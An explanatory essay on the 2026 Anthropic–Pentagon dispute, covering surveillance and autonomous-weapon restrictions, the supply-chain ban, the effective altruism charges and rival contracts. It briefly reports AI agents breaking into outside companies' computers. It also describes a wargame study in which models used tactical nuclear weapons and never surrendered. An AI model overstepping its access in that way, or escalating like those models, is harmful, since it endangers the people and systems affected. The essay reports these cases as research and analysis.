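Researchers have tested language models on military decisions, mostly in simulations. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios about crises, interventions and alliances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended escalation significantly less often than some others, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All seven gave different advice depending on which country they were advising. A commander who changes suppliers might therefore get more aggressive advice without realizing it. The researchers compared the models with one another but did not measure whether their advice would have led to good outcomes.

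In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, for which he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing. These results are alarming, but 21 games is a small sample, the models may have treated the exercise as a game, and newer models may behave differently.

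Neither study tested whether a model can recognize a lawful target. Even a low error rate can be dangerous in that job, because lawful targets are usually rare. If a system scanned 100,000 vehicles and buildings, of which 100 were lawful targets, and classified 99 percent of both targets and non-targets correctly, it would flag 99 lawful targets and 999 other vehicles and buildings.

The system finds 99 of the 100 targets, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 objects, which is 999. Of the 1,098 objects it flags, 91 percent are therefore not targets. A force that fired at every flagged object would mostly hit things it had no right to attack.

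A person who spent 30 seconds on each flagged object would remove most of the errors, if they examined each one instead of simply trusting the machine. Checking them all would take about nine hours, which is too long during a missile attack.

A military can also reduce the problem by searching where targets are common. If the same system scans 1,000 objects and 100 are lawful targets, it flags 99 correctly and 9 wrongly, so about 8 percent of its flags are wrong. The directive's limits on area and time can help in this way. The figures are invented and do not describe Claude, but they show that a weapon's safety depends on where troops send it and who checks its choices, as well as on its accuracy in tests.

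### Amodei's arguments

Amodei gave two different reasons for restricting autonomous weapons. One, which he gave in his emails to Michael and his statement of 26 February, was that Claude and similar models were not reliable enough. He did not oppose the weapons permanently, and wrote in the statement that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

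In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was more worried about autonomous weapons that work. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. Amodei feared that a few people could command a huge army of armed drones, with nobody to refuse their orders. He saw this mainly as a danger from autocracies, but thought that a democratic government could also turn such an army against its own people.

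He wanted democracies to use military AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He considered mass surveillance of a country's own people illegitimate. He found autonomous weapons a harder case because democracies might need them against an enemy that had them, so he asked for great care and safeguards against abuse.

Amodei also explained in the essay why he thought obeying the law was not enough. He wrote that the government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Recording everyone used to be pointless because nobody could listen to it all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out who was loyal to the government. He made the same point in his February statement about the records that agencies can buy without a warrant. In the essay, he supported new civil liberties laws,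 or even a constitutional amendment.

His argument about surveillance is the stronger of the two. The legal gap exists, exploiting it has become much cheaper, and better models will lower the cost further. The argument does not depend on suspecting this administration in particular, since any later one would inherit the same data and tools. However, Anthropic could withhold only its own model. Other companies were willing to accept the Pentagon's clause, and a determined agency could use one of their models instead. The restriction would therefore have done little to prevent mass surveillance, though it would have kept Anthropic out of it.

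The two arguments for restricting autonomous weapons also conflict in a way that should have worried the Pentagon. One is that models are unreliable, which implies that the restriction should end once a model passes good enough tests. The other is that too few people would control an army, a problem that a more reliable model makes worse. Michael therefore had some reason to wonder whether Anthropic would ever agree to lift the restriction.

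### The Pentagon's reply

On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials also argued that existing law and the chain of command already controlled both uses. A general who breaks the law can lose his command or go to prison, and voters can remove the president who appointed him, but they can't remove Amodei.

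Parnell's claim that mass surveillance is illegal was true of some kinds, such as tapping everyone's phones without warrants. But he did not say whether he counted analyzing purchased records as surveillance, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Wyden that buying them required no warrant. His promise about weapons left a similar gap, because a commander who launches a drone that then picks its own targets is involved. The promise therefore did not exclude a weapon that the directive would call autonomous.

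Even if the Pentagon really planned neither use, it could sensibly refuse to agree to the two restrictions. Its plans might change in a war, particularly if an enemy deployed autonomous weapons first, and it might not want to have to renegotiate with a supplier at that moment. Anthropic could reply that a statement about present plans did not reassure it precisely because those plans might change.

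The chain of command provides more accountability for weapons than for surveillance. A wrong strike leaves bodies and wreckage, and investigators can often find out who ordered it. When the government buys people's records and analyzes them with a model, those people will probably never know. Voters can't punish a practice they haven't heard of, and surveillance can go too far even when a commander follows every order correctly.

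The Pentagon's objection to vague terms is harder to answer. Suppose military investigators looking for foreign spies buy location data from around a submarine base, and the data covers 200,000 local residents. Anthropic might call this mass surveillance, while the investigators would call it ordinary counterintelligence. Anthropic already let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, which contains many Americans' messages, so its restriction could not have covered every use that involved many Americans' data. The term "lethal autonomous warfare" is similarly vague. If Claude ranks a hundred targets and a tired officer approves one every ten seconds, lawyers could dispute whether a person made the decision.

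Better drafting could have reduced the uncertainty. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have borrowed the directive's definitions and banned Claude only from weapons that need the senior review, which would have exempted missile defense. For surveillance, they could have banned searches of purchased data about Americans unless investigators had a particular suspect or threat in mind. That rule would have allowed the submarine base example but not a search of a million people for signs of disloyalty. Even precise bans would not have met Hegseth's January order, because they would still have prohibited some uses the law allowed.

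## The ban of 27 February 2026 and the charge against effective altruism

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the country would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights. He accused Anthropic of trying to force the Pentagon to obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave those already using it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time.

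A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on X. He also ordered that nobody who did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which Trump had not done. According to The Washington Times (2026), Anthropic was probably the first American company to receive the designation.

### What the orders covered

The formal paperwork came the following week and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduces or describes all four orders.

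| Order | What it required | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's technology | None for most agencies, six months for the Pentagon and some others |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every military contractor, supplier and partner had to stop all business with Anthropic | None, though the Pentagon itself could keep using Claude for up to six months |
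| Hegseth's formal designation, 3 March | Anthropic could not supply products, directly or through a contractor, for the Pentagon's national security systems | None, with 30 days to appeal |
| Memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer, 5 March | Pentagon units had to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and write the ban into contracts | 180 days |

A company that makes boots for the Army might use Claude to answer its customers' emails. Hegseth's post would have required it to cancel its Claude subscription or lose the Army's business, but the formal designation would have let it keep both, because the emails have nothing to do with a national security system.

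Agencies began to comply on Friday, the day of the posts. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, a platform that offers AI models to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", with the explanation "per POTUS". On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. Over the next few days the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access, the Department of Homeland Security set up firewalls, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told Anthropic to stop work.

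Few of these agencies had a stake in the two restrictions. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also stopped using Claude, and any military case for the designation does not explain why a housing regulator had to do so.

Lockheed Martin promised to follow the president's direction and look for other suppliers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defense (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the orders meant for them. A judge suspended the measures on 26 March.

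### Hegseth's accusations

In one short post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of several things, beginning with insincerity. He wrote of "duplicity" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and said the company had cloaked itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism, which implies that Anthropic did not really believe in it. But he also complained that the company placed "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives", which makes sense only if it did believe in something.

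The financial evidence on whether Anthropic was only posing is mixed. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion shortly before the ban, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, so the company could afford to lose the contract for the sake of its reputation. It also won customers by refusing, with more than a million people a day signing up for Claude in the week after the ban. However, Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Hegseth had threatened those penalties before Amodei refused, so a company that was only posing would probably have signed.

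Hegseth also wrote that Anthropic's "true objective" was a veto over military operations. Michael's evidence for this was mostly the disputed meeting of 4 December. Anthropic's chief executive replied in a statement of 5 March, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), that the two restrictions covered "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military. The restrictions did differ from a veto, because someone with a veto could stop a particular raid, whereas Anthropic could not even see the raid. But a ban on a type of weapon also rules out operations that nobody has planned yet, and a commander who needs that weapon may not care whether the company refused that day or a year earlier.

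The accusation of disloyalty is the weakest. Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a "betrayal" and promised to find a "more patriotic service", but refusing the Pentagon's terms was disloyal only if a patriotic company must sell its product for every lawful use. Anthropic had also put its model on classified networks before its rivals did, and in his March statement Amodei offered to keep supplying it at nominal cost, with engineers to help, for as long as the transition took.

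Hegseth's most serious complaint was that "unelected tech executives" were trying to decide the fate of the armed forces. Others made this argument more carefully than he did.

### The democratic argument

Ben Thompson argued in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology business newsletter Stratechery, that the Pentagon decides how to use American military power and answers to an elected president. He objected that Amodei, whom nobody elected, wanted to restrict on his own authority what the Pentagon could do. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, took the same view. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that people who want defense companies to go beyond what the law requires in choosing their customers want a "corporatocracy", in which executives control foreign policy.

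This argument works even if Amodei was right about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Suppose the head of another AI company has large investments in China and forbids the military to use its model in a war over Taiwan. Americans who think that is a terrible decision can't vote him out, whereas they can vote out a president who uses AI badly, and Congress can investigate the president's officials. The people who supported Amodei's restrictions might have felt differently about a supplier with the opposite moral views.

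A general-purpose model also gives its maker more power than an ordinary supplier has. A company that won't sell the Army a certain missile doesn't affect the rest of the Army's work. Claude could analyze intelligence, plan operations and write software, so a condition on its use applied to all of those jobs. The military had also come to depend on it. More than a week before the deadline, a senior defense official told Axios that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass" (quoted in Duffy, *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*). If the few companies able to build such models all set the same conditions, the government would have no other supplier, and those companies would in effect be making military policy.

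The Pentagon gave its own version of the argument in a statement on 5 March, saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Fortune (2026) took as a veiled reply to Amodei. Both Luckey and Altman had reasons to please the Pentagon, since Luckey sells it weapons and Altman had just taken over Anthropic's classified work, but those interests don't make their argument any weaker.

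Some commentators aimed the argument at effective altruism in particular. According to Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, effective altruists believe they can calculate the correct moral position, and the trouble starts when they think this entitles them to override constitutional processes. The criticism has some merit, because a person who is confident in a calculation may be impatient with voters who haven't done it, and the OpenAI board's removal of Altman in 2023 gave critics an example. But people in every movement think they are right, and Anthropic did not override anyone by declining to sell on certain terms.

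Thompson also made a much harsher argument, which Gruber (2026) quotes at length. If a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he wrote, the United States would have every incentive to destroy the company. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, warned at a conference that technology companies that take people's jobs and also defy the military will end up nationalized, according to Fortune (2026). These may be good predictions of what a powerful state will do, but they don't show that the state would be right to do it. The nuclear comparison suggests a more democratic way to take control, since Congress put nuclear technology under a civilian commission through legislation, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

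### The replies

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said in Metz, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, that the Pentagon's "correct response is to just cancel the contract and walk away." On this view Anthropic was setting conditions on its own product, not governing anyone, and the Pentagon could reject those conditions and buy from a competitor, as it soon did.

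This reply is stronger the more easily the military can switch to a competitor. In February 2026 other companies were willing to accept the Pentagon's clause, but moving classified systems to a new model would take months. The Pentagon had made itself dependent, though, by building those systems around one supplier whose two restrictions had been in the terms from the beginning.

Suppliers also limit what the military can do in other ways. Weapons makers often keep the technical data for equipment they sell, so troops need the company's help to repair it. The comparison is imperfect, because a manufacturer that withholds data is protecting its profits, not restricting which lawful missions the military can carry out. OpenAI announced three limits of its own when it signed with the Pentagon, on mass domestic surveillance, on directing autonomous weapons and on high-stakes automated decisions,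 but it had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic was therefore asking for something less common than its defenders sometimes suggested, though suppliers do sometimes attach conditions.

A different reply to Thompson and Luckey came from Birchtree, a personal blog, which questioned who represents the voters. It pointed out that Congress had passed no law on military AI and had never defined a fully autonomous weapon, and that Hegseth was enforcing his own memorandum. Duffy, at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar point. She wanted Congress to set the legal limits of AI in war and surveillance, rather than a company's terms of service or "some men in a room".

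The government can answer that voters elected the president, Congress gave the Pentagon its powers to fight and buy equipment, and a use that no law forbids is lawful. It can add that officials can't wait for a new statute every time someone invents something. But the same reasoning also supports Anthropic's position, because no law required it to sell Claude without conditions. Congress could have settled the matter either way, regardless of Anthropic's usage policy.

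In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) criticizes both sides. He credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other large AI company had, but he thinks whether AI helps pick bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's courage. He also objects that Anthropic wrote a long constitution telling Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, then told *Time* that its military models "wouldn't necessarily" learn from it. Abiri takes this to mean that the constitution does not govern military models at all, which goes further than what Anthropic said.

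In 2023 Anthropic invited about a thousand Americans to propose principles for a model, and about half of their principles overlapped with the company's own list. Abiri complains that Anthropic ignored this experiment in its 2026 constitution. He has a point about legitimacy, but such a survey would not have settled whether the Pentagon should buy location data, and the public might well have chosen looser military rules than Amodei did.

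The democratic argument is least convincing as a defense of the ban. It supports the Pentagon's right to refuse Anthropic's terms. It might also support keeping Claude out of systems that contractors build for the military, since Anthropic's restrictions could affect the troops through those systems. But it doesn't justify stopping the boot company from using Claude for its emails. A guest interviewed in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* agreed with the administration that political leaders should decide when autonomous weapons are ready, but called the punishment "the real question".

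Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, told Metz that the Pentagon seemed to want to destroy Anthropic's entire business because it disliked the company's "general political vibe". He called this "beyond the pale". Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the designation "massive overreach". A group of former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote to Congress that the law was meant for companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow. Luckey, by contrast, said in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) that he would have gone further than Hegseth.

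### Officials' use of the label in September

The administration began using the phrase "effective altruism" regularly only in September, by which time the subject had changed. AI agents had broken into outside companies' computers over the summer, and several heads of AI companies, including Altman and Amodei, were calling for slower development. Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax". An official Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and that Sacks had again attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the posts as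 part of a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

Hegseth had used the phrase in February to attack a supplier's contract terms, but officials were now using it against anyone who wanted to slow AI down, including Altman, who had accepted the Pentagon's clause.

A memo against the movement began circulating in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House, though several writers have called it a White House memo. The adviser named both Amodeis and called Anthropic's connections to the movement "the Anthropic knot". The adviser also accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds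 over Americans.

The adviser exaggerated a real disagreement. Effective altruists do give people in other countries equal weight, and some worry about the suffering of shrimp or the interests of future AI systems. Giving foreigners equal weight is different from putting them first, but in practice it means most of the money goes abroad, because a dollar does more good there. A politician whose slogan is "America First" has an honest reason to object to that.

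The movement was also a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, 70 percent of its members leaned left, about 69 percent were men and 75 percent were white, and their average age was 32. Forlini (2026) argued in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation were using the attacks to discredit wider worries about AI before those worries led to laws. The timing fits this argument, since officials took up the phrase the same week they rejected calls for a slowdown.

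### Did effective altruism cause the break?

Officials probably used effective altruism as a label for a company they already saw as an opponent. The Pentagon demanded that every AI supplier allow "all lawful uses", so a company with no connection to the movement would have faced the same ultimatum if it had insisted on the same two restrictions.

The formal papers support the same conclusion. In the memorandum of 2 March, Michael gave four reasons why Anthropic had become a greater risk: it wanted terms stricter than the law, it had asked for a role in approving operations, it had used the talks for publicity and become hostile in the press, and it had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. The passages the court quotes do not mention effective altruism. This is only moderate evidence, because a careful official would leave a complaint about someone's philosophy out of a document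 that a judge might read.

The court found that officials had tied the punishment to Anthropic's "rhetoric and ideology". Trump and Hegseth had both used the word "strong-arm", which the court took to mean that the company was putting public pressure on the Pentagon. On that reading, officials were angry mainly because Amodei had argued with them in public. Trump did not mention effective altruism in his post. He called Anthropic left-wing and woke, which suggests he saw it as an ordinary partisan enemy.

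The movement may still have been an indirect cause. Many of Anthropic's founders and first investors came from circles that had worried about AI for years, which helps explain why the company cared enough to risk so much. But the two restrictions don't fit the philosophy well. Effective altruists try to count everyone's wellbeing equally. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and its policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, which suggests concern for the Constitution more than for humanity as a whole.

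#### Amodei's leaked memo

Amodei gave his own explanation on the night of the ban, in a memo of about 1,600 words to more than 2,000 employees. He wrote that "the real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic were that it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He added that the company had supported AI regulation, told the truth about issues such as job losses, and kept to its restrictions "with integrity". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a political committee supporting Trump.

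He was just as harsh about OpenAI's Pentagon contract. He thought its technical safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", because a model can't detect whether a person is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is processing came from Americans. He also wrote that the phrase about "bulk acquired data", which the Pentagon wanted to delete from Anthropic's contract, exactly matched the use that worried Anthropic most.

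The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) made the memo public on 4 March. Amodei apologized the next day "for the tone of the post" and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He said that he had written it within hours of the two bans and OpenAI's announcement, and that it was already out of date. He did not say which of its claims he now thought were false.

The memo is good evidence of what Amodei believed that night but weak evidence of officials' motives. He had no special knowledge of those motives, and he had reason to prefer an explanation in which Anthropic was being punished for its honesty. Anthropic had indeed opposed the administration on regulation. But the lack of a donation can't explain why Hegseth demanded "all lawful uses" from OpenAI and xAI as well, though it could help explain why Anthropic's punishment went so much further than a canceled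 contract.

Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the leak, so the leak did not cause it, and the court saw no sign that officials knew about the memo when he signed. The leak may have made a settlement harder. People involved in the discussions told Semafor that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the memo appeared. But the Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic the same day as the leak, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Some of Anthropic's own investors were frustrated with how Amodei had negotiated. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that it was "an ego and diplomacy problem".

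#### Personal and commercial motives

Personal dislike seems to have mattered, though the evidence comes from anonymous officials. The official who complained about removing Claude also promised to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand". Another told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had advised against Amodei meeting the president because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Their sources described a White House full of Floridians who thought Anthropic employed too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians".

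The case for a commercial motive is weaker. Michael had held stock in xAI, and OpenAI took over Anthropic's classified work within hours. But Altman told the Pentagon it should not designate Anthropic, and an OpenAI official said publicly that the company was working to get the label removed. Three days after the ban, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use its models for domestic surveillance. Some observers concluded that the Pentagon had given OpenAI what it refused Anthropic, and that the reason must be political. The word "intentionally" weakens their argument, because the Pentagon could still analyze Americans' data collected while watching foreigners.

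### How effective altruists answered

Effective altruism has no leader who could reply to Hegseth, and its members responded in different ways. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, addressed three charges against Anthropic and its supporters: that they were hypocritical, undemocratic, and naive to think a state would let a company set conditions on something so powerful. He called the charge of hypocrisy "completely wrong".

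Some people who worry about AI risk defended Anthropic without liking it. In *The U.S. Department of War's war on Anthropic*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom wrote that he had recently been highly critical of the company, but that it would be a mistake to conclude he was on Hegseth's side. His position counts against the idea that the movement and the company act as one, because someone can think Anthropic is racing toward a dangerous technology and also think the government should not ruin it for refusing a contract.

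The movement's organizations spoke up more in the autumn. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them in good faith. He saw the attention as an opportunity, and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York in October as a sign of recovery after FTX. He also said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since for years global health had received much more of the movement's money. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good to have no spokesperson, even if that meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

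Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, was less comfortable with the silence. She wrote that much of the movement was not speaking up and that the public was judging it by a loud minority who say AI will kill everyone. She added that many members don't believe this, including some who work on AI safety.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired many of the movement's founders, gave the angriest reply. In Singer (2026), *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, he wrote that donors following GiveWell's advice had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, while the administration had cut foreign aid and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. He said he was not an "AI doomer" himself and thought AI could go well.

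Singer's reply counters the claim that effective altruists care more about shrimp than about people. It doesn't address the democratic argument, because someone can save many lives and still have too much influence over a government. He also helped his opponents a little by writing that effective altruists had inspired the heads of AI companies to call for a slower pace, because that was exactly the influence the administration had been complaining about.

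People with no sympathy for Trump also criticized effective altruism. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called the movement a "dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization", and warned that the company's stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued in the left-leaning New Republic that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. These critics share Hegseth's suspicion of rich technologists who claim to know what is good for everyone, but anyone who distrusts concentrated power also has reason to worry about the Pentagon using the same technology without restrictions.

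## How the Pentagon replaced Claude, February to October 2026

Within hours of the ban on 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, which reportedly helped propose targets in the war with Iran during that time.

Besides OpenAI, the Pentagon could turn to xAI. It had approved xAI for classified work earlier that week, making it the second company to get that approval, after Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael recalled in an August podcast interview that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and had needed time to bring in others, according to the transcript in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). News of the xAI deal came out on 23 February, and Hegseth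 gave Anthropic his ultimatum the next day.

### OpenAI's first terms

On 28 February OpenAI published the main clauses of its agreement with the Pentagon, though not the whole contract, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. OpenAI nevertheless claimed that the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

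The Pentagon agreed not to let OpenAI's model "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". If senior officials approved a drone that picks its own targets, and no other rule required a person to control each attack, the clause would not stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model in that drone. Anthropic's restriction would have ruled out Claude, whatever the officials had approved.

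The surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other existing rules when handling Americans' "private information", and prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of it. But the Pentagon's manual treats anything the public can buy as publicly available, so its lawyers could argue that location records from a data broker were not private. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Fortune (2026) that letting AI analyze such records in bulk could amount to mass surveillance.

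### The revision of 2 March

Critics noticed the gap over the weekend. Altman took questions on X and then asked Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told employees that announcing the deal so quickly had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published additional terms, which the two sides had agreed on but not yet signed.

Under the new terms, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also accepted that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" using personal data it has bought. Its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the models.

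In some ways these terms go further than Anthropic's restriction. They cover surveillance of a single American, while Anthropic objected only to mass surveillance. They also keep the models out of the agency best equipped to spy on large numbers of people.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" partly undo this. Tech Policy Press asked how they apply to incidental collection, or picking up Americans' information while looking for something else. In the earlier example, the investigators around the submarine base could say they intended to find foreign spies, even though the model had examined 200,000 residents' movements. Anthropic's term "mass surveillance" was also vague, but a lawyer could at least have used it to argue about the number of people involved.

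The revision also makes the breakdown with Anthropic harder to explain. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), Michael's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Three days later the Pentagon accepted a limit on using such data. A Pentagon official told Axios this showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". If the source described the offer correctly, the Pentagon either gave way to public pressure or thought the word "deliberate" left it enough freedom to use the data.

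### Contract, law and technical controls

OpenAI says its limits rest on its contract, existing law and technical controls. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government purchasing at George Washington University, doubts that the contract can restrict the Pentagon much. She points out that OpenAI's clauses mostly refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon itself interprets. If the Pentagon decides that a use is lawful, it can go ahead, and OpenAI can only complain afterward.

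The complaint might achieve little. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. Many recent AI deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, which are more flexible but give a supplier only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the surveillance or attack would already have happened.

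OpenAI also says that the contract refers to the law and Pentagon policy as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. This would matter because Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 in June. The published text only partly supports the claim. Its testing requirement cites the directive with its 2023 date, but the text gives no date for the "Department policy" that determines when a person must control a weapon.

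OpenAI's technical controls are more promising. The company runs its models in the cloud with what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers, or programs that check how people use a model. OpenAI employees with security clearances also work with the Pentagon. Anthropic had none of this for Claude Gov, so on paper the Pentagon gave OpenAI more practical power to stop a military task than it had given Anthropic, which it accused of seeking a veto.

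It is unclear whether OpenAI could use that power. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical filters as well as contract terms. Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", but he expected a competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

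OpenAI argues that cloud-only service also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would have to carry the model on board. This argument works well for a drone whose radio the enemy is jamming, but less well for a gun or missile launcher at a base with a reliable connection, since a model in a distant data center could in principle choose the targets and send them over the network.

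Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concluded that the published contract language did not meaningfully restrict the government. It expressed doubt that any contract could, and called for Congress to make rules for every supplier. Anthropic's bans would have given a lawyer a stronger case than OpenAI's clauses. But Anthropic could not have detected most breaches, so it is hard to say which company's terms would have prevented more misuse.

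### xAI, Google and the May agreements

xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause without publishing its contract. Google, whose Gemini model was already on GenAI.mil, followed in the last week of April. Its new deal covers "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, and gives the company no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

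*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google had also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI who examined the terms, concluded that Google would have to remove any filter that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other parts could weaken its promises too.

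| Subject | Anthropic's two restrictions | OpenAI after 2 March | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance | The model "should not be used for" mass surveillance, which experts consider unenforceable |
| Data bought from brokers | Anthropic wanted to keep a phrase about analyzing bulk data | No deliberate tracking of Americans with it; incidental results are unclear | No guarantee like OpenAI's, according to Bullock |
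| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | The model may not direct them independently where rules require human control | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight, again with no enforceable duty |
| Technical control | Claude could refuse a task, but Anthropic could not monitor or block uses | OpenAI runs and updates its own filters | Google must adjust its filters when the government asks |
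| If the government loosens its rules | The bans stay in place | OpenAI says the old rules still apply | More uses become lawful, so Google's permission grows |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released its full contract, as Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* noted, so the comparison is incomplete. On the known terms, though, the Pentagon got a better deal from Google in April than from OpenAI in February.

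On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its secret and most highly classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Some were still finalizing their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

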